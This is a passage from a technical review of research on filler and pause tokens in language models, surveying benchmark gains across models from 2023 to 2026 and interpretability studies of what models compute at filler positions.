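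Adding pauses only in fine-tuning produced smaller gains on some benchmarks and losses on others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.5% to 6.9% with 10 pauses and to 6.5% with 50. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining strongly biases a model toward answering quickly.

The models in the "pretraining only" column were tested without pauses, so any gain there must come from better training rather than from extra computation before the answer. The paper reports clear gains of this kind only on CoQA and PhysicalIQA, and concludes that on most tasks the benefit of pausing at both stages comes from what the model computes at the pauses.

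The best number of pauses depends on the task. On GSM8K, 10 worked best and 50 almost eliminated the gain, while SQuAD scores were higher with 50. The model trained with pauses at both stages still performed well with half the usual number, but its scores dropped sharply when it was tested with none. Testing such a model without pauses would therefore underestimate its ability, and comparing its scores with and without them would exaggerate their benefit. The fair comparison is with a separate model trained and tested without pauses.

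The smaller model gained on six of the nine benchmarks, not including SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it may lack the capacity to carry out enough different computations to make full use of the pause tokens, although one might expect a small model to need them more.

### Adding fixed tokens after pretraining

Because pretraining is expensive, later researchers have mostly tried to teach existing models to use empty tokens. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) fine-tuned three models with pause tokens, and all three scored lower than before. Qwen3-8B solved 78.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, down from 82.4%. The original model wrote about 1,205 tokens per problem, including its working, while the pause model used 142, most of them pauses. The pauses were therefore a poor substitute for written reasoning, but this comparison didn't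 test whether they beat an equally short answer without pauses.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, compared fine-tuning with pause tokens to ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. For Qwen3-1.7B, placing pauses right after the question lowered the average mathematics score by 0.9 points and raised the average coding score by 1.4. Placing them between the steps of the written solution raised both scores by about 2.5 points.

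Kim and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the way pauses change training. They trained a small transformer on one kind of number sequence and then on another. With a pause after every number, it learned the second kind just as well but forgot far less of the first. Its error on the first kind was about 1.5, compared with about 6 without pauses. Pauses in training can protect what a model already knows, even if the test has no pauses, so a higher score after pause training is weak evidence that the model computes anything at the pauses.

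Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, obtained much larger gains from fixed tokens without any special pretraining. They append a series of short blocks of new tokens to the question, the same for every question, and train the model in two stages:

1. After each block, the model has to produce the next step of a written solution. It can see the blocks so far but none of the other written steps, so anything it needs from earlier steps has to come through the blocks.
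2. The written steps disappear, and the model has to give the final answer after each block.

Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.1% on GSM8K this way, compared with 23.9% after fine-tuning on questions and answers alone. Fine-tuning on full written solutions gave 49.1%, but the model then took about 26 times as long to start its answer. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.8% this way, 36.2% after training on questions and answers alone, and 66.9% after training on full solutions, so the advantage of written reasoning was much larger for that model.

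It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the extra positions. The model trained on blocks also learned from written solutions, which the direct-answer model never saw. Its accuracy after the second stage stayed at about 43% over a wide range of block numbers and sizes. It would probably have risen clearly if every extra position added useful work. Later blocks did change some answers, and they corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

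This method succeeded on school mathematics problems, whose steps often build on one another, while step-by-step demonstrations failed on 3SUM. One difference is whether the feedback trained the model to work without seeing earlier steps. Pfau and colleagues mixed examples with written steps and examples with dots, and a model could learn the written ones by reading the earlier steps. Aichberger and Hochreiter hid those steps, which forced the model to produce each result from the blocks. The limit on serial depth still applies, because the chain of steps has to fit within the model's layers, but many school problems may be short enough to fit.

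### Reinforcement learning and imitation on Qwen3-235B

Training on pair sums or on hidden written steps gives a model fairly detailed guidance on what to compute before the answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, gives much less guidance. Ramji and colleagues saw this difference when they taught models to reason in a new vocabulary of 64 meaningless tokens. Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500 with reinforcement learning alone and 90.8% when a warm-up came first. During the warm-up, information from a written solution could reach the answer only through the new tokens. The model chooses these tokens itself, so they can add serial steps, unlike dots.

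Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to use filler. The model had previously gained from filler only in a narrow range of settings. The prompt allowed it to write a limited number of filler tokens before its answer and listed types to choose from, such as counting sequences, colours and animal names. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each exactly correct answer. The training directly adjusted only the probabilities of the answer tokens, so it could influence the choice of filler only indirectly.

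The model still came to use some kinds of filler far more than others. On products of two four-digit numbers, it settled on fruits, colours and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) after about 30 training steps. On nested arithmetic, its choices kept shifting until late in training. It also produced sequences of its own, including cities and shapes.

Training made the model better at multiplication, but the improvement didn't depend on filler. Without filler or solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. In a test on 10,000 problems after training, the model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers supplied by the tester and 73.30% with random numbers it wrote itself. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

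That large test covered only random numbers. In other measurements after training, reported without a margin of error, a counting sequence helped by 2.0 points and NATO words hurt by 1.7. Before training, NATO words had helped by 2.9 points. If these figures hold up, the model came to favour NATO words on multiplication even though they made its answers worse, so a strong preference for a filler doesn't show that the filler helps.

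During training, filler gave a small benefit when models had repeated attempts at a problem. On multiplication, self-written filler raised pass@8, the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight attempts, by 1.07 points over attempts without filler. Baherwani and colleagues report little gain in pass@1, the share solved in one attempt. Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@8. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem and one that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 99.6% and the second has 50%.

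They tentatively suggest that filler makes the model's answers more varied without making any single answer more reliable. They speculate that the model may explore several candidate answers at the filler positions within one forward pass, but they have no direct evidence for this. Varied answers alone would explain the pattern. When the model writes its own filler, differences in that text between attempts may be enough to vary the answers. They propose drawing many answers from the stored results of one filler sequence, which would remove that source of variation.

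Baherwani and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5, which does gain from filler, write filler sequences for arithmetic problems, and fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on the outputs. They varied the type of filler, trained on either the whole output or only the answer, and tried keeping only the problems that Opus had solved. Qwen learned to reproduce the sequences and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate when it answered without them. A counting sequence contains no trace of what Opus computed while processing it, so Qwen could not copy that computation from the text.

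### From trained models to deployed ones

The 3SUM result shows that a standard transformer can learn to compute over dots that carry no information, and the failed runs show that it does not learn this easily. Failures support narrower conclusions than successes because each one covers a particular model, dataset and method. For instance, Qwen3-235B received no feedback on intermediate results in the imitation experiment, while the successful 3SUM models and the Llama models with memory blocks did.

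None of these experiments can establish whether a commercial model uses filler, which researchers can learn only by testing the deployed model. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to benefit. They expected the skill to emerge if ordinary text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts, and enough worked examples of such splitting. An outsider can't check whether it does when a model's training data is secret. But Brauer and colleagues note that some recent models gain from filler without training aimed at it, so special demonstrations are evidently not always necessary.

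## Tests of filler on models not trained for it, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers tried filler on Claude and GPT models and found almost no gain. By late 2025, several newer models solved clearly more problems with filler than without it. In 2026, the largest measured gain from fixed filler was about 30 points. Both the models and the tests had changed, so the reversal has more than one possible cause.

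### The first tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined why a chain of thought improves answers. A model that writes out its working also gets more tokens to compute over. If those tokens helped regardless of their content, the written steps might not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

To test whether extra computation alone explains the benefit of a chain of thought, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with ellipses, each made of a space and three periods. For the question "5! equals what?", they replaced 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 with rows of ellipses, then asked for the final answer. They increased the filler in steps of five tokens, from none to the length of the longest chain of thought among 100 samples, so the model had as much room as a real chain of thought would have given it. They concluded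 that the extra computation alone does not seem to explain the benefit.

Sachan ran similar experiments in the same year. Summarizing both sets of results, Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with filler as when they answered directly on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. In Sachan's experiments, the model wrote the filler itself, for example the alphabet or the numbers up to 20. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number.

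GPT-4 was a partial exception. Its accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose by about 10 points, and Sachan saw a similar gain with a second prompt. It did not improve at continuing quadratic sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a trend. Sachan also tested the older GPT-3 models on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and found no benefit. In hindsight, Sachan thought BIG-Bench Hard was probably the wrong benchmark, because its tasks depend on long chains of sequential steps and filler adds only parallel computation.

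### Blank characters in small open models

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, September 2025) reported gains in some much smaller models. The researchers tried six kinds of filler (spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes and padding tokens) without giving the models any solved examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with spaces as filler. The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

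| Model | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | 1,024 spaces | 2,048 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6 | 43.9 | 43.7 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 45.9 |

SmolLM2 gained more on ARC, a set of school science questions, where 64 spaces raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 53.0%. Its largest gain with any filler was 12.4 points. Very long filler greatly reduced accuracy. With 8,192 spaces, the three largest models scored between 17% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

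Jang and colleagues suggest that the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity, but a simpler explanation is also possible. The test compares only the probabilities of the option letters, so filler that changes a model's preference for one letter over another can change the score without any extra reasoning. The results also depend on the filler character. Llama did best with its end-of-text marker, although a run of spaces of the same length adds as many positions.

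Accuracy was also much higher when the filler came before the label "Answer:" than when it came after. When a long run of spaces follows the label, the most likely next token is another space.

Jang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2-13B, through its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score, but in the last few per cent they began to raise it slightly. After the model had learned to follow instructions, line breaks added about one point. The developers had not trained it to use filler, so this small benefit was a by-product of ordinary training.

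### Repeating the question

Repeating the question also adds tokens before the answer, but unlike dots, these tokens carry information. The first results on repetition conflict. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier (2024) repeated the question in the HotPotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions benchmarks and found that this neither helped nor hurt.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt instead. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on ten versions of seven benchmarks. Repetition did significantly better in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was a lenient 10%, but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about three or four significant results in each direction.

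The gains were largest where the order of the prompt had put the model at a disadvantage. In one task, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. With two copies, the model already knows which name it needs when it reads the list the second time. Gains on multiple-choice questions were also bigger when the options came before the question.

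This may also explain the null result from 2024. Unlike repeating the whole prompt, repeating only the question doesn't show the model the passage containing the answer a second time.

As a control for prompt repetition, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with periods to the length of two copies and told the model to ignore them. The extra positions alone did not improve performance, so the benefit of repetition on these benchmarks came from the second copy's content. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models often begin their written reasoning by restating the question anyway.

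### The finding of late 2025

Unlike earlier tests, Greenblatt's experiments found that filler helped the strongest commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all gained from it, according to Brauer and colleagues' summary. On questions that link three facts, counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Baherwani and colleagues add that repeating the question worked as well, and say the ability to benefit from filler emerged in recent models.

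These models are closed, so outsiders can't examine what happens inside them. The two July 2026 papers extended the work to open-weight models and a wider range of filler.

### Four tasks on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a clear intermediate result that the model has to find before it can answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent without filler and with filler that worked well.

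| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two-fact addition | What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon? | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter position | What letter does the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, end with? | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | See below | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

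In the equations task, a few made-up variables have given values and others are defined in terms of them. For example, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129, while ignoring variables that aren't needed for the answer. Kimi K2 got an easier version with smaller numbers, so its scores on this task are not comparable with DeepSeek's.

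The largest gain came on the task with the longest visible chain, but filler could produce that gain by adding only parallel work, without extra serial depth. The model can combine steps before it knows the variables' values. For example, twice cad minus 29 equals four times bec minus 71, and the model can work out the 4 and the 71 without knowing bec. It can also look up several variables at once. Accuracy alone doesn't show which method the model used.

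Each prompt with filler began with five solved examples that contained the same kind of filler, and the instructions gave the number of filler tokens that would follow the question. The comparison prompts also had solved examples, but no filler. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues used only facts that the model could recall reliably when asked directly, so the gain is less likely to have come from facts the model barely knew.

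Counting filler gave DeepSeek V3 a small but statistically significant gain of about three percentage points on two-fact addition. With filler, 135 of the 1,500 questions went from wrong to right, and the reported significance level implies that between 80 and 90 went from right to wrong. Filler therefore changed far more answers than the net gain suggests.

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on one-fact addition, and most of the benefit came by 100 to 500 items. Scrambled versions of the counting sequence and the alphabet levelled off about 10 points lower. Scrambling doesn't change the number of positions, so that number can't be the only factor. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler works if it doesn't disrupt the model. With very long filler, the benefit stopped growing and then shrank. Filler placed before the question gave no gain.

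With filler, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Qwen3-480B rose from 43% to 47% on letter position but gained nothing on addition, although it is similar in size to DeepSeek V3.

### Thirteen models on the same problems

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the same two sets of 1,000 problems. One set was nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, modelled on Greenblatt's problems, and the other was multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows the ten models whose replies the researchers could prefill. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not allow prefilling, so their results, including Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic, may be inflated.

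| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Uplift | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
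| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

The paper describes its margins of error as 95% intervals, but most are the size of one standard error for 1,000 problems. If the two scores are independent, a difference of less than about four points can easily be chance for a model that gets around half the problems right. By that standard, the arithmetic gains of Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models are clear, and the other seven models show no effect. On multiplication, the gains of Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are clear, and those of Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7 are borderline. Kimi K2.5's three-point gain is also some evidence of an effect, because scores near 100% vary less by chance.

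All seven models that didn't gain on arithmetic are open-weight. Most of them solved few problems without filler, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler can't help a model that lacks some minimum ability at the task. DeepSeek V3.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because without filler it scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5, which gained 8.7 points. Models near 100%, such as Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication, had almost no room to improve.

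Filler could also help with a second task that the model does without writing out its work. In another experiment, Opus 4.5 had to write "N/A" in place of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its multiplication in the remaining cases stayed as accurate as before. This rule is easy to apply, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules, which depended on the remainder after dividing by 3 or 7.

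Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-number rule, but it got much worse at multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues think it learned a shortcut that hurt its performance on the main task. Its result is therefore weaker evidence than Opus 4.5's about whether a model can do two things at once.

### Filler type, examples and instructions

Counting had no effect on Qwen3-235B's accuracy in the comparison of models, but the model can use filler on some tasks. Baherwani and colleagues also tested it with 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, prime numbers, American states and placeholder Latin. Every kind improved its accuracy on a third task, counting the variables in a short piece of code. None helped on nested arithmetic, and the effect on multiplication depended on the filler and the number of solved examples.

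With no solved examples, filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered Qwen's multiplication score. With ten examples, the kinds of filler that had done the most harm became the most helpful. Adding examples had a less dramatic effect on how many kinds of filler helped at all. With 100 filler tokens, 12 of the 17 kinds raised accuracy with no solved examples, 16 with two, 12 with ten and 9 with twenty. The average gain was 1.6 points with two examples and 0.1 points with twenty.

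Some of these differences are probably noise, since the researchers made many comparisons and most effects were small. But the effects varied widely between kinds of filler without examples, and much less with them. Examples that include the filler may simply show the model that a strange string of numbers is part of the format and that a short answer should follow.

When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples. Adding a Fibonacci sequence as filler raised this by 1.5 points. Animal names reduced it to zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Filler that was one quarter animal names and the rest Fibonacci numbers also caused such outputs. A model can therefore score low with filler because it didn't answer in the required format, even if its ability to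 multiply was unchanged.

The same model reached 99.3% without filler when the researchers used it through an outside provider. This gap of almost nine points is about as large as many of the gains from filler, so comparisons are much more reliable within one installation of a model than across two.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much less sensitive. Almost every kind of filler helped it and none hurt, with counting the best. Baherwani and colleagues used the repeated word "pause" to separate the effects of position and instructions:

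| Condition for Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| "Pause" after the question | +8.9 | +6.7 |
| The same, with no mention of filler in the instructions | +9.0 | +5.9 |
| "Pause" before the question | +1.6 | −1.6 |

The model gained just as much when the instructions didn't mention the filler, so the gain didn't come merely from a hint to think before answering. Putting the same filler before the question made the prompt just as long but gave no significant gain, as expected from the architecture.

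In one multiplication setting, Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt. Some gains must therefore come from something other than work on the question at those positions, so the filler's position is not conclusive evidence of useful computation.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers repeated the filler test on GPT-6 Astra. They put a count from 1 to N after each problem and added a sentence about the filler to the instructions. The provider reported no hidden reasoning tokens for any of the roughly 71,000 answers. The table shows accuracy without filler in per cent, corrected for lucky guesses, and the change in percentage points at each filler length.

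| Benchmark | No filler | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Hash | 20.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Strategy test with numerical answers | 92.5 | −14.2 | −12.3 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The evidence for a gain in mathematics is strong, with 897 problems and a 95% interval of 10.0 to 14.6 points for the gain at N = 500. Without filler, Astra fell 22.9 points short of a perfect score, and filler closed more than half of that gap. Increasing the filler from 500 to 1,000 numbers made no clear difference. The evidence for a gain on science questions is weaker because the benchmark has only 188 of them. Astra scored at least 99% without filler on three other benchmarks, which left almost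 no room for a gain.

The strategy test has only 106 questions, but the drops at 10, 50 and 100 numbers are too large to attribute to chance. The shortest filler did the most harm, which suggests that prompt length was not the cause. The added sentence in the instructions, or unrelated numbers in a test whose answers are numbers, could have confused the model, but the researchers did not test either explanation. Averaging the mathematics and strategy results would hide both effects, so one figure for the uplift from filler can be misleading even for a single model.

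### Why the results changed

The simplest explanation is that models became better at using filler. Pfau and colleagues warned in 2024 that the failures of existing models did not rule out success at a larger scale. GPT-4's improvement on GSM8K in 2023 fits this explanation, as does the benefit that appeared late in OLMo-2's training. The comparison of 13 models is better evidence because it used the same problems and kind of filler for every model. In that comparison, Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic, while other large models gained nothing.

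Neither size nor release date predicts which models benefit from filler. Filler did not help GLM-5 on either task, but it helped the older GLM-4.7 a little on multiplication. Among the small models that Jang and colleagues tested, the smallest gained the most. If scale matters, its effect probably also depends on the training data or method.

The choice of task explains part of the change. In early 2025, Leviathan and colleagues found that padding with periods did not help DeepSeek V3 on the benchmarks they used. In 2026, Brauer and colleagues found a gain of 30 points for DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations. The two teams may have used slightly different versions of the model, and their prompts differed, but even within the 2026 tests the model's gain ranged from 3 to 30 points depending on the task. The early studies mostly used standard benchmarks, where many questions require either recalling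 a fact or working through a long chain of steps, and extra parallel work helps little with either.

Putting filler in the solved examples probably helps some models, as the results for Qwen3-235B suggest, but it can't account for the whole effect. Brauer and colleagues kept the structure of the examples the same in every condition, and accuracy still varied with the type, length and position of the filler. Jang and colleagues saw gains without any examples. Conversely, Sachan's prompts had three solved examples, and GPT-3.5 still didn't benefit from filler.

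The 2023 results are therefore best read as correct for the benchmarks and prompts used then, but they are weak evidence that those models could not have used filler on any task. Separating the explanations would require giving an older model the equations task with filler in its examples. Neither of the July 2026 papers did this, and neither tested a model from 2023.

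## What happens inside the model at filler positions

A row of dots could help a model in two ways. The model might work on the question at the dot positions, for instance by looking up a fact, and use the result when it answers. Or the dots might help even if no such work happens there, perhaps by making the expected format clearer or changing how the model spreads its attention. Both would raise accuracy, so telling them apart requires reading or altering the vectors inside the model, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models.

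### Where the attention goes

At each position, attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. Brauer and colleagues averaged DeepSeek V3's attention maps, which are tables of these weights, over 100 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The position where the answer begins gave 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. Filler changed how the remaining 10–30% was distributed.

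Without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, while the dots received 13% when there were ten of them and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots directed 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots directed about 20% to earlier ones. An indirect path through the filler had replaced most of the answer position's direct attention to the question.

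Jang and colleagues looked at one multiple-choice question about the enzyme creatine kinase, which Gemma-3-4B got right only with 16 spaces as filler. In the middle layers, some of the spaces attended strongly to the word "kinase", and at layer 23 of 34 they attended to the correct option. This is weak evidence, because the same filler lowered the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 60.0% to 57.5%.

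A more general weakness of attention maps is that they show which tokens the model could have taken information from, but not what information it took. The weights must add up to 100%, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to tokens with no useful content, called attention sinks.

### Reading values with the logit lens

At the end of a forward pass, the network multiplies the last layer's vector at each position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to a vector from an earlier layer. If 74 is the highest-scoring number at a filler dot, the model probably represents 74 at that position.

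Bharadwaj applied the lens to his four-layer 3SUM model. At the dot positions, the first two layers mostly gave numbers from the omitted working. Dots began to appear in layer 3 and dominated layer 4, which suggests that the model computed the numbers first and then overwrote them with the dot it had to produce.

Brauer and colleagues found a clear layout in DeepSeek V3, which nobody had trained to use filler. One of their questions was the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6). They checked how often the highest-scoring number at each layer and position exactly matched the first number, the second number or the sum. The table gives the highest match rate for each, over the 244 questions the model answered correctly with ten dots.

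| Value | Where the lens reads it best | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| First number | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first number is easiest to read at the label before the dots. Like the dots, the label is fixed text after the question, so it can serve the same purpose. The numbers appeared in a similar layout in Kimi K2, and in DeepSeek V3 with counting sequences or with 50 dots. Without filler, the sum was still readable with the lens at the answer position, but the two numbers were only weakly readable and not at separate positions.

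The layout doesn't seem to be an artefact of the lens. Brauer and colleagues also used a Jacobian lens, which accounts for how a change at one layer would carry through the later ones. It gave the same layer and position for each of the three values, with shares within two points of those in the table. But a value can be readable without affecting the answer.

### Transplanting the filler between questions

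To find out whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question to another. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93 (162). The researchers run the model on the Mozart question (the donor) and save the keys and values at the filler positions. Then they run it on the Elizabeth question (the target) and overwrite the filler part of its KV cache with the saved copy. The dots are the same in both prompts, and the question before them still mentions Elizabeth. If the model uses what it stored at the dots, it should become more likely to answer 128.

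Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible next tokens. In 13% of pairs it ranked first, so the model gave the donor's answer. The share was 22% among pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

The method also worked for values that the model had to calculate. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs, but changed it to the donor's answer in only 6%. Most of the other changes were errors, probably because the model still had access to the original question, which conflicted with the transplanted information.

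Brauer and colleagues tested whether the positions found with the lens were the ones that mattered for two-fact addition. They used two questions with different first numbers but the same second number, and transplanted different parts of a 53-position filler region.

| Transplanted positions | Rise of the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the lens often read the first number | 65 places | 4.4% |
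| The other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |

The 12 positions accounted for almost all of the effect. When the researchers varied the second number instead, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. These results are the best evidence so far that a model works on the question at filler positions, because they link particular values at particular positions to the answer.

This evidence does not fully explain the uplift. The transplants show that DeepSeek V3 relies on the filler when it is present. Without filler, the model retrieves and adds the same numbers at other positions, so filler may only change where some of this work happens. Brauer and colleagues ran the transplants only on DeepSeek V3, so the evidence for Kimi K2 is limited to lens readings.

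### A gain that doesn't depend on the question

Baherwani and colleagues used attention masking, which prevents chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones. They gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplication problems without solved examples, followed by about 100 filler tokens of counting. In one condition, they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. The vectors at the filler positions therefore held no information about the two numbers, although the answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler.

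The model solved 57.3% of the problems without filler, 60.9% with normal filler and 60.7% with masked filler. The gain was nearly the same with masked filler, so it did not come from the model working on the question at the filler positions.

A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems could partly be noise, but accuracy also rose in a second set of runs, from 41.8% without filler to 47.2% with it and 48.8% with the mask. The paper doesn't explain why the baseline was so much lower than in the first set.

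Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler tokens' attention to single sources, such as the question alone or the other filler tokens. Blocking attention between filler tokens lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%, and they suggest that these tokens build on each other. However, accuracy without masking ranged from 47.2% to 50.8% across runs, so a drop of this size is weak evidence. They found no single path that accounted for the whole benefit of filler.

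The masking result covers one model on one task. The prompt had no examples, so a cue about the format might have been especially useful. With ten examples, the counting and pi-digit filler used in the main masking test did not improve accuracy, so there was no gain for masking to remove.

### Patching and probes on the same model

On a different task, Qwen3-235B does seem to build up information about the question in the filler. Baherwani and colleagues had it count the variables in a short piece of code. Animal names as filler helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They compared the two with activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They copied the residual stream at all filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time.

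| Layer patched | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the accuracy gap recovered (%) | 95 | 93 | 111 | 114 | 79 | 54 | 40 | −13 | −7 | −6 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that early layers establish the benefit. But at layer 0 the vectors contain little more than the tokens themselves, so patching there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, which should close the gap. The decline after layer 30 is more informative. Patching at layer 70 is too late to help, which suggests that the answer position has already received whatever it uses from the filler.

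Patching a single position recovered almost nothing. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as animal names alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

To test what information a set of vectors contains, researchers train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict something from the vectors and check it on new examples. Here the probe predicted the correct number of variables, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. With vectors averaged over the whole filler, the probe reached 70.0% accuracy at layer 75 for animal names and 54.7% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56.0% for a probe on the model without filler.

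The filler that helped more also held more information about the answer. This fits with the model doing useful work at the filler positions, but Baherwani and colleagues point out that a model may not use all the information a probe can find. They did not run the masking test on this task, so they have not shown whether the gain would disappear if the filler positions could not attend to the code.

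### Filler as a shift in the model's activations

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose a mechanism that needs no computation at the filler positions. They put a row of slashes between the instructions and the question, and explain the effect through the way attention shares out its weights. If the slashes take 10% of a token's attention, the other tokens keep 90% of what they had before:

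new attention output = λ × old attention output + b

Here λ is the share that remains (0.9 in the example) and b is what the slashes contribute. Because the slashes are all alike, b points in nearly the same direction for every token. The filler therefore scales down what each token receives and adds a roughly constant vector.

The result passes to the layer's feed-forward part, where each unit produces a number called an activation. Shi and colleagues found fewer activations near zero and more large ones after the change. Digits, mathematical operators and conjunctions normally have many activations near zero, so the researchers suspect that the shift strengthens signals that matter for reasoning.

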